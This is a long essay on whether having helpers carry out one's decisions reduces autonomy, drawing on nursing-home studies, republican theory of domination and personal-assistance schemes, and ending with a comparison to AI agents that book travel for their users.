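The score for deciding how to use their time was about as high, at 72%, but only 33% felt fully self-determined in activities in and around the house, and only 15% in helping and supporting other people. Bölenius and colleagues suggest that people have less control over things that depend on the outside world. The figure for helping others may also be low because someone who delegates the help is no longer giving it themselves, as when a grandmother pays a babysitter to look after the grandchildren she used to look after.

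### A talk, some choices and a plant

The best-known experiment on choice in nursing homes took place in Hamden, Connecticut. The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that many residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), they compared two floors with similar residents, choosing at random which floor got which treatment. At a meeting on the fourth floor, the home's administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, and they were given choices to make and a plant to look after. At a meeting on the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and the staff made the decisions and looked after the plants.

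Three weeks later, the fourth-floor residents were more alert and active than those on the second floor. According to World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, their average happiness had also risen from 6.31 to 6.65, while on the second floor it had fallen from 5.99 to 5.84. These averages come from 45 people, about half the residents of the two floors. Because each condition was tried on only one floor, a cheerful aide on the fourth floor or a bad week on the second could have produced the same difference.

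The experiment owes much of its fame to a follow-up 18 months later, which reported that 7 of the 47 fourth-floor residents had died, against 13 of 44 in the other group. But Langer and Rodin had miscalculated the test statistic for this difference. The psychologist Christopher Green (2014) found that their published correction lowered it from 3.14 to 1.74. On the corrected figure, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. Green also ran a more common test on the raw numbers, and that result didn't meet the usual threshold either.

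According to the correction, quoted in the McKnight's article *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, the result was "only marginally significant" and should be interpreted more cautiously. Few people seem to have noticed. The psychologist James Coyne, whose criticisms the article reports, pointed out that scholarly works had cited the study 848 times and the correction six times. *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, a paper on the social side of ageing, still describes Langer and Rodin's work as demonstrating health benefits. The correction does not affect the results from the first three weeks, but it leaves little reason to believe that looking after a plant helps people live longer.

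Even if every result had held up, the experiment would not show whether doing things matters apart from deciding them. The fourth floor got a talk, choices and a task all at once. For the plant alone, there are four possible arrangements, and Langer and Rodin tried two of them:

| | Resident waters the plant | Staff water the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Resident decides when | Fourth floor | No group |
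| Staff decide when | No group | Second floor |

To test directed help, researchers would have to compare the two groups in the top row. Residents in both groups would decide when to water the plant, but one group would water it themselves and the other would have a member of staff do it on their instructions. If both groups did equally well, the benefit would probably come from deciding. If the first group did better, doing the watering would matter too, though perhaps only as exercise. The McKnight's article makes this point by listing the filling, stooping and reaching that watering plants involves, and Coyne thinks changes in physical habits could explain why residents do better with plants or pets.

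Later studies of felt control and survival have had mixed results. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* followed a national sample for 12 years and found that people with a stronger sense of control were less likely to die, after allowing for age and other differences. But *Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time*, a study of very old people, found that believing one controls one's own life had no significant effect on survival. It suggests that accepting one's limits may be an advantage at that age. Neither result shows whether it matters who does tasks such as the washing, since someone with a full-time assistant may have a strong sense of control and someone who does everything alone may have a weak one.

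### Losing abilities through disuse

The evidence that unnecessary help reduces ability is more direct, though still thin. In 1982 Jerry Avorn and Langer published an experiment in which nursing-home residents did worse at a puzzle after someone had helped them with it. The residents could do the puzzle before they were helped, so their limitations cannot explain the whole result.

But a puzzle is an unusual task because most of the work is deciding where the pieces go. A helper who fits a piece without asking takes over both the decision and the movement. If the helper instead put each piece where the resident pointed, the resident would get nearly as much practice as if she had moved it herself. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about help that takes over than about help that follows instructions. The result may also have little to do with practice, since a resident could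 reasonably conclude that she seems incapable when someone steps in to help with an easy puzzle, and stop trying.

Some care professionals describe the same thing happening with much more important abilities. *Quality of Life of Older Persons* reports interviews with social service providers, one of whom says that untrained carers at home had turned "semi-dependent" people into completely dependent ones because changing a diaper is more convenient than getting someone out of bed. This is one person's testimony, and it favours the kind of service that person works for. But the motive is plausible, since Schnelle and colleagues found that helping someone to the toilet takes longer than changing them.

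A randomised trial at a teaching hospital gives some support to the idea that people keep more of their abilities when staff help them use those abilities. The hospital assigned 651 patients aged 70 or over either to usual care or to a unit with handrails, uncluttered hallways and a programme that encouraged patients to look after themselves. Patients from the unit were better at basic daily activities when they left, and 14% went on to long-term care institutions, compared with 22% of those given usual care. The unit also planned discharges carefully and reviewed patients' medicines, so the fact that patients did more for themselves may explain only part of the benefit.

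A comparison of two Dutch care homes shows how staff can take small tasks away from residents while still respecting their decisions. For *Exploring how residential care facilities can enhance the autonomy of people*, Boumans, van Boekel and colleagues (2021) observed daily life in the homes for 56 hours and interviewed board members, staff and relatives. In both homes, staff asked residents what they wanted and usually took the answers seriously. When one woman preferred French fries to the boiled potatoes on the menu, a staff member ordered some from the restaurant in the building.

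One home served food and drink the way a hotel or restaurant would, with staff bringing coffee with milk and sugar and serving meals on plates. In the other, staff put the milk and sugar on the table for residents to add themselves, encouraged those who could pour their own coffee to do so, and let people serve themselves at meals. Boumans and colleagues concluded that residents of the first home had less executional autonomy over eating and drinking. Staff there saw serving people as part of being hospitable.

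This is close to the comparison that Langer and Rodin's experiment lacks, because the homes treated residents' decisions similarly but left them different amounts to do. But Boumans and colleagues observed only four residents closely and didn't measure the effects of this difference, such as whether anyone in the first home forgot how to pour coffee or felt less in control. Pouring the milk also involves a decision, since someone who pours it herself chooses how much to have without anybody needing to ask.

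The residents observed had moderate to severe dementia, which makes it hard to apply the result to people who can make their own decisions. A woman with dementia may add milk only if she sees the jug, and she may not be able to ask for it. A woman who can make her own decisions could tell the waiter to leave the jug on the table. She might also enjoy being served, as many people do in restaurants. And if she already can't lift the jug, she won't lose the ability to pour because someone else does it for her.

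The same is true of much of the help that disabled people direct. Jana Hrdá can't lose the ability to dress herself by having an assistant, because she doesn't have that ability. The risk of losing an ability is greatest for people who can still do the task slowly or with difficulty. But doing more can also harm them. Ratzka warns that people who insist on managing alone may wear out the muscles they have left. Whether using an ability preserves or damages it depends on the person's condition, and she may need medical advice to decide how much help to take.

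A person who accepts help can weigh the risk of losing an ability like any other risk, but it is easy to miss. Suppose a woman can dress herself in forty minutes and an assistant can do it in ten. Accepting help is a reasonable choice on any given morning. If she makes the same choice every morning for five years, she may no longer be able to dress herself, although she never decided to give that up. Collopy's distinction between immediate and long-range autonomy is useful here, because the assistant does what she asks each morning while she gradually loses an option.

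### Giving the orders and wanting to join in

Research on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, has had to distinguish deciding from doing in many settings. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers from 1990 to 2022. The largest group, 33 papers, dealt with ageing and accessibility. In 122 papers, autonomy or agency involved execution, meaning taking an active part in a task or its outcome. In 99, it involved making choices. Many included both, and 36 focused on decisions with little or no attention to execution.

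These numbers reflect how researchers use the words, which is loosely. Only 58 of the papers gave an explicit definition. So a majority of papers treating execution as part of autonomy doesn't settle whether it is, and neither does Collopy's choice of terms.

Bennett and colleagues cite several papers that linked deciding without acting to a reduced sense of agency. In supported living, people's sense of themselves benefited when they did everyday activities on their own. People who communicated with a helper's support lost some flexibility when they were less involved in carrying things out, and so did some users of intelligent technologies. Losing flexibility partly means losing control over details, such as how the morning wash is done.

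Two studies of multiplayer games had one player direct and the other act. In the first, by Gonçalves and colleagues, players who gave the orders said they wanted "more agency in the action", such as shooting monsters and rescuing people. Some players also complained that they depended on each other too much to feel autonomous. The study did not include a version with more independent roles, so it is unknown whether those players would have felt more autonomous in one.

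In the second study, Karaosmanoglu and colleagues used a virtual-reality game. They described agency as passing to the player who made the decisions, but also said that the acting player's agency increased because that player could noticeably affect the game world. Having a visible effect seems to give people some sense of agency even when they are following someone else's plan.

Players kill monsters in a game only for fun, and most of the fun is in the action, so a player who only gives orders misses much of what she came for. A woman who asks her assistant to take out the rubbish probably doesn't feel that she is missing out. The game studies are therefore good evidence that directing can feel like a poor substitute for acting, but only for activities that people enjoy for their own sake.

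Bennett and colleagues also describe experiments in which people's sense of agency did not match what had happened. A machine sent a small electric current into their muscles, making them respond to an event faster than they could have by themselves. When the researchers delayed the current slightly, people felt more strongly that they had acted, although the machine still moved their muscles before they could.

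If people can feel that they did something when a machine did it, feeling in control is an unreliable guide to actual control. Defenders of directed help therefore can't treat a resident's contentment as proof that she has kept her autonomy, nor can their opponents treat a game player's frustration as proof of lost autonomy. Bennett and colleagues warn that organisations could exploit this by making people feel autonomous while reducing their real choices. They cite companies that let workers manage parts of their own schedules, and the workers ended up skipping toilet breaks.

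### What older people mean by independence

Asking people what they value about independence can also show what they lose when others act for them. For *Participation, autonomy and control are shared concepts within older people's interpretations*, Taylor, Frost and Ball (2025) interviewed 14 people aged 75 or over who lived in their own homes. Each had a somewhat different idea of independence, but three elements kept coming up. Participation meant taking part in activities that mattered to them, autonomy meant being able to make their own decisions and act on them, and control meant having a say in whether and how they received help.

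The last of these is very close to Brisenden's definition of independence, and it allows an independent person to have help. The element of autonomy is less clear, because "act on them" could include acting through a helper. The participants also gave more weight to their attitude than to their physical abilities or surroundings. That fits the independent-living view, but people who have already lost some abilities may have revised their idea of independence to suit what they can still do. With 14 participants, Taylor and colleagues could show the range of views but not how common each is.

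What people mean by independence may also depend on where they live. *The Meaning of "Independence" for Older People in Different Residential Settings* (Hillcoat-Nallétamby, 2014) used Collopy's work to interpret what older people in private homes, extra-care housing and residential care said about independence. Van Loon and colleagues cite it for the observation that nursing-home residents can decide how they want to live but need others to carry out those decisions.

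Reviews mostly treat choice as the main part of autonomy. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care* found that residents described autonomy as following their own will and making their own choices about matters such as food, sleep, clothes and visitors. *Definitions of Ageing According to the Perspective of the Psychology of Ageing* reports that autonomy, as older people described it, differed from independence and included guiding their caregivers.

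But many residents also want to do things themselves. Schweighart, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2022), in *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents*, reviewed 41 studies separately from ten that used one particular questionnaire. More than half of the 41 found that residents thought it essential to do things for themselves, have a say in decisions and keep as much autonomy as possible. The review combines these wishes, so we cannot tell how many residents would be satisfied with only having a say. It would not satisfy at least one resident, who was recovering from a stroke and said she would love to walk to the toilet on her own. Some other residents wanted staff or their doctor to make the final decisions about their care.

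*Identity construction in the very old* describes a woman called Mary who collects her medication from the chemist, although the shop could deliver it. She explains that she never knows when she will be in, and that she goes on Fridays, when she also buys ham and rolls. If she could no longer walk, she could have the pills delivered, but she would lose the outing. If an assistant pushed her to the shops in a wheelchair, she would have both. She might find that taking part in the trip was what she had cared about, or she might miss walking. The study presents the errand as part of how she maintained her sense of who she was, and she might not feel the same about herself if someone else had to push her.

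### Whether any of this is a loss of autonomy

A person can lose an ability without losing autonomy. Defenders of directed help could say that the woman who can no longer dress herself still controls what she wears, as long as her assistant turns up. Before she lost the ability, though, she could have dressed herself on days when nobody came. If autonomy is control over what happens in her life, she now has less of it on such days. Even the independent-living view therefore has a reason to care about preserving abilities, although it values them only as a way of keeping control.

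Feeling in control is less closely tied to autonomy. The Swedish survey and the residents who relied on staff willingly suggest that people can have others act for them and still feel in charge. Residents complain most about having no say, as when staff tell someone who wants the toilet that she went a couple of hours ago. This evidence counts against the idea that all help feels like a loss, but it doesn't refute the second view, whose defenders can reply that people may lose some autonomy without feeling it.

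That reply is fair, but if someone can lose autonomy while keeping her abilities, feeling in control and getting everything she decides on, no experiment could detect the loss. Even the missing comparison with the plants would not settle the question. If residents who gave watering instructions did just as well as residents who watered the plants themselves, defenders of the second view could still say that the first group had less autonomy. If the first group did worse, defenders of directed help could say that those residents had lost exercise or enjoyment rather than autonomy.

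The evidence is more useful for deciding which tasks to worry about. People said they wanted to do particular things themselves, such as making a bed, arranging a closet, walking to the toilet or joining the fight in a game. Others were glad to be rid of cooking. This fits the earlier conclusion that someone loses something when a helper does a task for her only if she wants to do it herself. The residents' remarks can't show how common such wishes are, and an aide can't tell from someone's diagnosis whether she cares about arranging her own closet.

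## Whether control over the helper is secure

The residents who were glad to stop cooking still needed someone to cook for them. When a decision takes effect only through another person, that person can respect it one day and ignore it the next. This is the third point on which the three views differ.

Two hypothetical women, Vera and Olive, get exactly the same help. An assistant comes at eight to get each of them up and dress her as she asks, and another comes at night. Nobody has refused either woman anything in a year. Vera hired her assistants herself, knows two other people she can call, and could give any of her assistants notice tomorrow. Olive's assistants come from the only agency in her valley. She has no savings and no relatives nearby, and if the agency sent someone rougher, or nobody, she would have no one to complain to. A researcher who shadowed both women all year would record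 no difference in the help they received.

### A power that nobody uses

Republicans would say that Olive is less free. Republicanism here is a tradition in political philosophy that goes back to Roman writers and has no connection with any modern party. Its best-known living defender, Pettit, defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in choices that she is in a position to make, where "arbitrarily" means roughly that nothing obliges him to respect her interests. He dominates her even if he never interferes, as in the classic example of a slave whose master never beats him, but only because the master happens to be kind.

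The philosopher Tom O'Shea, in *Disability and Domination* (2018), applies this idea to people with mental disorders and cognitive disabilities. They are a different group from people who need physical help, but much of his argument carries over because it is about who holds power. He describes two harms of being at someone's mercy, fearful uncertainty and servility, which follow even if nothing happens. Olive, for example, may laugh at her assistant's jokes and say nothing about the cold water.

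O'Shea's handbook chapter *Civic Republican Disability Justice* uses the political theorist Frank Lovett's definition of domination, which has three parts, each a matter of degree: how hard it is to leave the relationship, how far the outcome depends on a will that nobody controls, and how much the powerful person can do. Both women's assistants are equally able to leave them lying in bed, but Olive can't go elsewhere, and nobody holds her agency to account.

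This goes further than the earlier test for the woman who ended up in trousers, which asks what would happen if she changed her mind. Olive passes that test, since her assistant would fetch something else. A republican also asks what would happen if the assistant changed his mind. *A life of one's own* (De Wispelaere and Casassas, 2013) quotes Pettit's requirement that a person's freedom hold "no matter what the feelings of others happen to be". If their assistants turned against them, Vera would have a bad day or two and then get up as usual, but Olive might not.

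The philosopher Matthew Kramer, whose criticism O'Shea discusses, thinks that freedom depends on how likely interference is. He imagines a gentle giant who could tyrannise a whole community but dislikes bothering people so much that he goes to live in a cave. It seems strange to call his neighbours unfree. If Olive's assistant is as unlikely to interfere as the giant, perhaps Olive has lost no freedom.

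O'Shea answers with the example of a kindly care worker who would never interfere with anybody. His client often can't be sure of that, so she may be intimidated anyway. Even if she is sure, she still acts only with his permission, while he needs no such permission himself, so her standing is lower than his.

The first answer depends on how well the client knows her assistant, and after ten years with him she might know him very well. The second doesn't depend on that, but it describes an inequality between two people more than a loss of control. Someone who defines autonomy as control over what happens could accept the inequality and still ask what Olive is unable to do. This dispute matters less, though, for people who need help all day. The giant's neighbours never have to ask him for anything. If Olive makes twenty requests a day, that is 7,300 a year, and an assistant who refused only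 one in a thousand would refuse her about seven times. He could also retire, or the agency could send him elsewhere, so even on Kramer's view, Olive is probably worse off than Vera.

### Refusing to help

O'Shea (2017), in *Civic Republican Medical Ethics*, calls the power to give or withhold help at will "assistive arbitrary power". It is a little odd to call a refusal to help "interference", because an assistant who would rather not take a woman to the cinema has only declined to do something, unlike one who locks her in her room. Some refusals do count as interference on the usual republican account, such as when a pharmacist refuses for no good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine. O'Shea leaves open whether the power to make milder refusals is domination in the strict sense, but he argues that it does much the same damage when the help meets a basic need and the person has few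 alternatives. That seems right, since a woman who can't get out of bed alone has as much reason to humour an assistant who might not come as one who might lock her in.

Another difficulty is that a helper must have some power in order to help. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman points out that anyone able to help a woman up the stairs is also able to throw her down them. This is true of both Vera's assistants and Olive's. O'Shea replies that such power becomes less arbitrary if its holder can't abuse it with impunity, and that republicans needn't sacrifice everything else to eliminate domination. If so, Vera's security depends on what would happen after a helper abused his power or refused to use it for her.

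### Five safeguards

A person who directs a helper can have several kinds of protection, and each works against a different threat:

| What she has | What it protects her against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The power to choose and dismiss the helper | Being stuck with someone careless, rough or overbearing | Nobody else applies for the job |
| Control of the budget | An agency or official deciding who comes and what for | Whoever funds the budget cuts it |
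| The power to set the hours | A rota deciding when she gets up | The helper agrees to the hours and doesn't come |
| A substitute | Illness, resignation or a refusal on the day | The substitute doesn't know about her bad shoulder |
| Somewhere to complain | Mistreatment, and unfair decisions by the funder | The answer comes too late, or the matter is too small |

If Olive gained the right to dismiss her assistant but had nobody else to call, using that right would leave her in bed. Having a substitute available would protect her even if she never called one. O'Shea makes this point about people who rely on relatives and friends. He thinks it would be neither practical nor desirable to make a husband account for how much help he gives his wife. But if she knows she could get help elsewhere, she is less beholden to him, whether or not she ever does.

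Controlling the budget protects a disabled person against some people by making her depend on others. De Wispelaere and Casassas distinguish domination by individuals from domination by the state. They favour direct payments, public money that she uses to hire her own help, and find the control these offer "hard to fault". But an official still decides how much she gets, so they also want her to have a legal right to challenge every stage, from the assessment of her needs to the quality of the service. They concede that legal action takes knowledge, energy and persistence.

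O'Shea is less impressed by rights to complain. The person who complains starts a process and then waits while professionals run it, so other people are still acting for her. He would add an unconditional basic income, which would make it easier to leave a bad relationship and couldn't be withdrawn by officials from someone who annoyed them. This would help Olive a little, but a basic income of the usual size would hardly pay for round-the-clock assistance, so she would still need funding that officials have more discretion over.

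### What supporters of independent living put first

Mladenov (2019), in *What is good personal assistance made of?*, reports a survey about which features of personal-assistance schemes give users choice and control. He wrote descriptions of 138 features and asked people to score each from +3, for the greatest help, to −3, for the greatest hindrance. The invitation went to 1,978 members and newsletter subscribers of the European Network on Independent Living, a disabled people's organisation. In early 2018, 54 people replied, including 35 who used personal assistance. The 47 who named a European country of residence came from 21 different ones. With 54 respondents, the highest possible total was 162, and these ten features came top:

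1. Users can choose their assistants (130).
2. Health and safety rules protect the assistants (124).
3. Appealing against a needs assessment is simple, transparent and free (123).
4. Users qualify whatever their family situation (120).
5. Users keep their assistance when they move within the country (120).
6. Users can appeal against the assessment (119).
7. Users set the times, including nights and weekends (119).
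8. The scheme follows the independent-living philosophy or the social model of disability, which holds that society disables people (118).
9. Users can dismiss their assistants (118).
10. The scheme treats assistance as a right (117).

The exact order of the features means little, because the first and tenth are 13 points apart, or about a quarter of a point per respondent. But choosing one's assistants stands out for how much respondents agreed on it. The worst score, −125, went to its opposite, a provider that appoints assistants without involving the user.

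The list includes three of the five safeguards. It omits holding the money and having a substitute, and respondents disagreed widely about schemes that provide assistance in kind instead of cash. The fourth feature protects against a risk that the table leaves out. If officials can refuse a woman assistance because she has a husband, they have chosen him as her helper, and she can't easily dismiss him.

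Fewer than 3% of the people invited replied, and 52 of the 54 respondents belonged to or worked with a disability organisation. They scored descriptions rather than their own arrangements. Users and non-users gave similar answers, which suggests that the scores reflect the movement's shared ideas at least as much as daily experience with assistants. The survey is good evidence of what committed supporters think gives people control, but it didn't test whether they are right.

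### Employing someone on somebody else's money

Steven Graby's doctoral thesis, *Personal Assistance: The Challenge of Autonomy* (2018), describes how these safeguards work for people who have several of them. In 2015 Graby interviewed 27 people in Britain. Thirteen employed personal assistants, 12 worked or had worked as assistants, and two had done both. Eight were already Graby's friends, and many had links with disability activism. The interviews show in detail how control can fail, but not how common a problem is.

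Elizabeth chose her assistants and could dismiss them. Then she moved to another local authority, which bungled the transfer and left her without funding for six months. She used savings and got help from her family, but her assistants still went unpaid for some weeks. Nobody could have blamed them for leaving, but they stayed and kept working until the money came. Elizabeth rightly called this "complete loyalty", but it also means that in those weeks she depended on their kindness almost as Olive does.

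Other employers worried that the same thing would happen to them. Grenville's impairment came from an accident and his needs are unlikely to change, but he feared that an assessor would decide that they had. He said of such officials that "they hold the purse strings". Jane's council told her it would cut her support by two thirds. She kept every hour by making a formal complaint, but it took six months and she had panic attacks while she waited.

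Substitutes also cost money. Charlie wanted to give sick pay but couldn't afford to pay both the sick assistant and the substitute. Jack had to ask her staff to choose between working fewer hours and giving up their two weeks of sick pay. When new assistants left Dawn after a few weeks because the night shifts exhausted them, her family sometimes filled the gaps. Several employers also struggled with tax. Anne knew nothing about employment law and considered the arrangement "a disaster waiting to happen", so she thought the council should be the legal employer.

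The assistants had problems too. One of them, Joanna, sometimes got her wages late because her employer had trouble with numbers and organisation. In another job she could have gone to a more senior manager, but here she and her employer had to settle everything between themselves.

Graby concludes that employer and assistant each have power over the other. The employer depends on the assistant to get through the day, the assistant depends on the employer for an income, and both depend on a funder with more power than either. Graby blames many of the difficulties on poor funding and support rather than on the idea of employing one's own assistants. This is convincing for sick pay and for Elizabeth's missing money, but more money alone wouldn't give Joanna anyone to take a dispute to.

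### When leaving the helper means leaving home

The employers Graby describes could at least replace an assistant and keep everything else the same. A nursing-home resident who can't stand an aide has to persuade the manager to assign someone else, or move out. The review *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care* found that timetables and staff attitudes limited residents' choices.

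Timetables limit people more predictably than attitudes do. Some republicans hold that power isn't arbitrary as long as known rules constrain it, and on that view the 8 p.m. bedtime at Ratzka's institution wasn't domination. O'Shea doubts that rules are enough if the people who live under them have no control over how they are made. Ratzka would surely agree, since he never complained that his bedtime was unpredictable.

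Staff attitudes can change from one shift to the next. O'Shea quotes a review of research with people who had intellectual disabilities and challenging behaviour, some of whom described being "at the whim of staff moods" in residential care. He also quotes Darby Penney, a former psychiatric patient, who felt most intruded upon in routine matters such as when to eat and when she could use the telephone. O'Shea calls this "micro-domination", the power to impose decisions that are individually too small to take to a court or tribunal but together have a large effect on someone's life. A mentally able resident who needs help with washing is in a different situation, but she depends on staff for just as many small things. O'Shea suggests regular meetings inside the home where residents can challenge its practices.

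One advantage of a home is that the manager finds a replacement if an aide falls ill, and the resident doesn't have to advertise the job or work out anybody's tax. Dawn's relatives might have welcomed that. The resident is more certain to get help than Dawn is, but has less say in what that help is.

### What the helper may refuse

Giving the person who needs help complete control over the helper would be the surest way to make that help secure, but it would wrong the helper. Graby cites the sociologist Julia Twigg, who argues that the ideal of the personal assistant can seem to require a worker to efface herself totally. Rivas, another critic, argues that the assistant does the work while the employer takes over its "authorship", and considers this an extreme form of alienation. Republicans also have reason to worry, because if Vera can dismiss her assistant on a whim and he needs the wages,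 she has the kind of power over him that Olive's agency has over Olive. *Are Workers Dominated?* (O'Shea 2019) includes a care worker's complaint that casual contracts have made colleagues' jobs more precarious.

Defenders of directed help can reply that controlling a task is different from controlling a person. Vera decides how and when her assistant washes her hair, but not what he thinks of her, whether he gets a break, or whether he resigns. Hrdá makes much the same distinction. Graby offers some support for this reply. All five assistants who had also worked in residential homes or for care agencies preferred being employed directly by a disabled person, although their pay was often poor.

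The line between task and person isn't always clear. One of Graby's interviewees, Carol, has a friend whose assistants sit at a separate table when she goes out to dinner. Keeping out of the conversation may be part of the task, or it may be the effacement that Twigg objects to. In Mladenov's survey, respondents split over whether users should regard assistants as "arms and legs" or "staff", with 22 positive scores, 16 negative and 16 zeros. More of them favoured regarding assistants as "colleagues".

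The reply also implies that if an assistant must be free to refuse a dangerous lift or to resign, the person who needs his help can never be completely sure of him. Her security has to come from having other people to call and the money to pay them. Vera can be secure with an assistant who is free to leave, as long as his leaving wouldn't be a disaster, and for that a substitute matters more than any power she has over him.

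### Whether Olive has full decisional autonomy

Olive makes her own decisions and nobody has overruled one, so in one sense she has full decisional autonomy. But she can decide only what to ask for, and whether it happens depends each time on people who could refuse without consequence to themselves. "Full" therefore describes Vera's position much better than Olive's.

Those who think deciding is enough could answer that Olive doesn't really direct her help, since she can neither choose nor dismiss her assistants. That would save their claim by restricting it to people like Vera. But the answer wouldn't work for Elizabeth, who was the boss in Ratzka's sense and whose control was still insecure because it depended on money that a council could fail to pay. Directing a helper is compatible with full decisional autonomy only if the person can count on the funding and on having someone else to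 call.

Nobody can count on these things absolutely. A non-disabled woman may wake up with flu and stay in bed all day, but she doesn't need anyone's agreement to get up. The safeguards are worth having to the extent that they bring Vera close to that position.

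## Where the comparison with an AI agent holds and where it fails

Vera might ask one of her assistants to book a flight, and software can now do that too. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as sending, buying, booking or editing, rather than only answering questions. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) describes an early one, OpenAI's Operator, which typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights. If directing a helper doesn't reduce a person's autonomy, it seems that directing an AI agent shouldn't either.

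Few writers on AI agents draw on the ethics of care. An (2025) does in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, citing Collopy for the idea that people can exercise autonomy by delegating tasks to others who carry out their decisions. But this takes up a single row of a table, and An doesn't work out what it would mean for AI agents. *Channelling, Coordinating, Collaborating* (2026) brings disability and AI agents together and observes that accessibility research has not yet treated agents as partners. Its framework is conceptual and still needs to be tested with disabled people. Kolt compares AI agents with human representatives in law and economics. The two design proposals that fit the comparison best come from research on how people use technology. Reading these works as being about directed help is an interpretation that their writers might not accept.

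### Who does what

Here is how the roles line up when the disabled person is the boss in Ratzka's sense:

| | Personal assistance | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The disabled person | The user, within limits the developer sets |
| Who carries it out | The assistant | The agent, which may pass parts of the task to other agents |
| Who can correct | The disabled person, at any point | The user, if the agent stops to ask or lets her interrupt; also the developer |
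| Who can dismiss | The disabled person | The user can stop using the agent; the developer can change or withdraw it |

The comparison holds well in the top two rows. The bottom two rows include a third party, the developer, who has no counterpart in Vera's arrangements, although Olive's agency comes close.

Those bottom rows help determine whether the user has delegated anything at all. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical work, argues that delegation lasts only as long as someone retains authority over how the agent pursues the goal. The legal definition of a human agent is similar. Kolt quotes the standard American version, under which an agent acts on behalf of the person who delegates, the principal, and "subject to the principal's control". This requirement is close to Ratzka's test of whether the user is the boss.

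### Handing over execution

*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) offers the clearest proposal for keeping the user in charge. It sets out nine roles for AI in extended reality, which includes virtual and augmented reality. In the adviser role, the AI helps the user deliberate, and in the next, "Agentic Worker", it takes over execution. The user delegates an outcome and sets constraints. The AI then proposes a plan with its steps, assumptions and uncertainties, and the two revise it until the user endorses it. While carrying out the plan, the AI asks for confirmation at certain checkpoints, and the user can pause it, override it or change the task at any time. In Piumsomboon's example, the AI drafts the queue of aircraft for a shift manager in air traffic control and hands conflicts back to the manager, who can reverse any clearance before it goes out.

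In this arrangement, users remain "the author of goals and approvals", which is close to what Brisenden meant by control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) recommends something similar, based on what people say they want from agents. But *Self++* is a blueprint rather than an experiment, so it shows only that a designer can describe an AI agent that would meet most of the independent-living movement's conditions. It doesn't show whether people who use such an agent keep control.

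### The agent's autonomy and the user's

People who build AI agents also talk about autonomy, but they usually mean the agent's. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. This definition does not involve self-government, and a highly autonomous agent may just be one that rarely asks questions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* calls an agent autonomous only if nobody retains authority over it.

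Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels by the role each leaves to the user. Their own example is a user who wants to understand the economic effects of generative AI. For someone booking a flight, the levels would look roughly like this:

1. **Operator.** The user does the planning and searches for flights herself. The agent summarises the refund terms if she asks.
2. **Collaborator.** They share the planning and the work. She might compare flights while the agent checks the baggage rules, and she can take over its part at any time.
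3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, but asks about her preferences as it goes. She can pause it and request changes, though she may not be able to take over.
4. **Approver.** The agent picks a flight and asks her to confirm it before paying. Otherwise it contacts her only when it gets stuck, for instance because it needs a password.
5. **Observer.** The agent books the flight. She can read a log of what it is doing and shut it down, but she can't change its course.

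The first three levels support the comparison with personal assistance, because the user can hand over more and more of the work and still say what she wants. Between consultant and approver, she starts to give up some of that say. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the agent might ask a consultant what she wants from the final report. It tells an approver that the report will be a casual document with bullet points, and offers other formats if she says no. The difference is much like that between an assistant who asks a woman what she would like to wear and one who holds up the trousers for her approval.

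The scale measures how involved the user is, and involvement includes both deciding and doing. Someone who clicks every button herself, but only where the software tells her to, is very involved yet decides almost nothing. Someone else might write such thorough standing instructions that an agent at the highest level makes none of the decisions she cares about. A more autonomous agent therefore doesn't always mean a less autonomous user, though it often will, because few people write instructions that thorough.

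### Booking a trip

Suppose Ines asks her agent to book a return flight to Lisbon for her cousin's wedding, leaving on Friday and coming back on Monday, for no more than €250. She has used the agent before and has given it a few standing instructions. A minute later she has a ticket. These are some of the choices that went into it:

| | Ines decided for this trip | A standing instruction covered | The agent settled |
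|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | Lisbon, Friday to Monday, at most €250 | No departures before 7 a.m. | A flight with a change in Madrid instead of a direct one |
| Refund terms | Nothing | Nothing | A non-refundable ticket for €182 instead of a refundable one for €240 |
| Data shared | Nothing | No marketing emails | The airline got her phone number, and the booking site stored her passport details |
| Payment | Nothing | Her credit card, never her debit card | Paying at once instead of holding the seat free for a day |

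The agent obeyed every instruction. Ines chose everything she would mention if a friend asked about her plans, and in that sense the trip is hers. But all her decisions for this trip are in the top row, and the refund terms could matter more than the change in Madrid.

Whether the cheaper ticket was a good choice depends on how likely Ines is to cancel. If she gets a full refund when she cancels, the refundable ticket costs her on average €240 multiplied by the chance that she goes. That is €228 with a 5% chance of cancelling and €120 with a 50% chance. The €182 ticket the agent chose is better on average only if the chance of cancelling is below about 24%. Ines's mother is seriously ill, and Ines thinks she has about a 50% chance of being able to travel. The agent didn't know this and didn't ask, although by the rule for when a helper should ask, this was the question most worth asking.

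An approval step might have helped, but only if it showed her the refund terms. If the agent had shown her "Lisbon, Friday to Monday, €182" and a button, she would probably have pressed it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the general point that having the final choice over whether to use an AI's output does not give a user control over the action the AI carries out. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping", in which users who have lost interest approve whatever comes up. But Ines might pay full attention and still approve the refund terms without knowing it.

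Defenders of directed help could reply that people who book their own flights also miss things. Ines might have clicked on the cheapest fare without reading the conditions, and nobody would say that she had lost decisional autonomy to the airline's website. The reply is fair for the phone number, which she would probably have typed in without thinking. It is weaker for the refund, because she would have had to choose between two prices on the website, and the word "refundable" might have reminded her of her mother. This somewhat supports the view that doing things oneself is part of autonomy.

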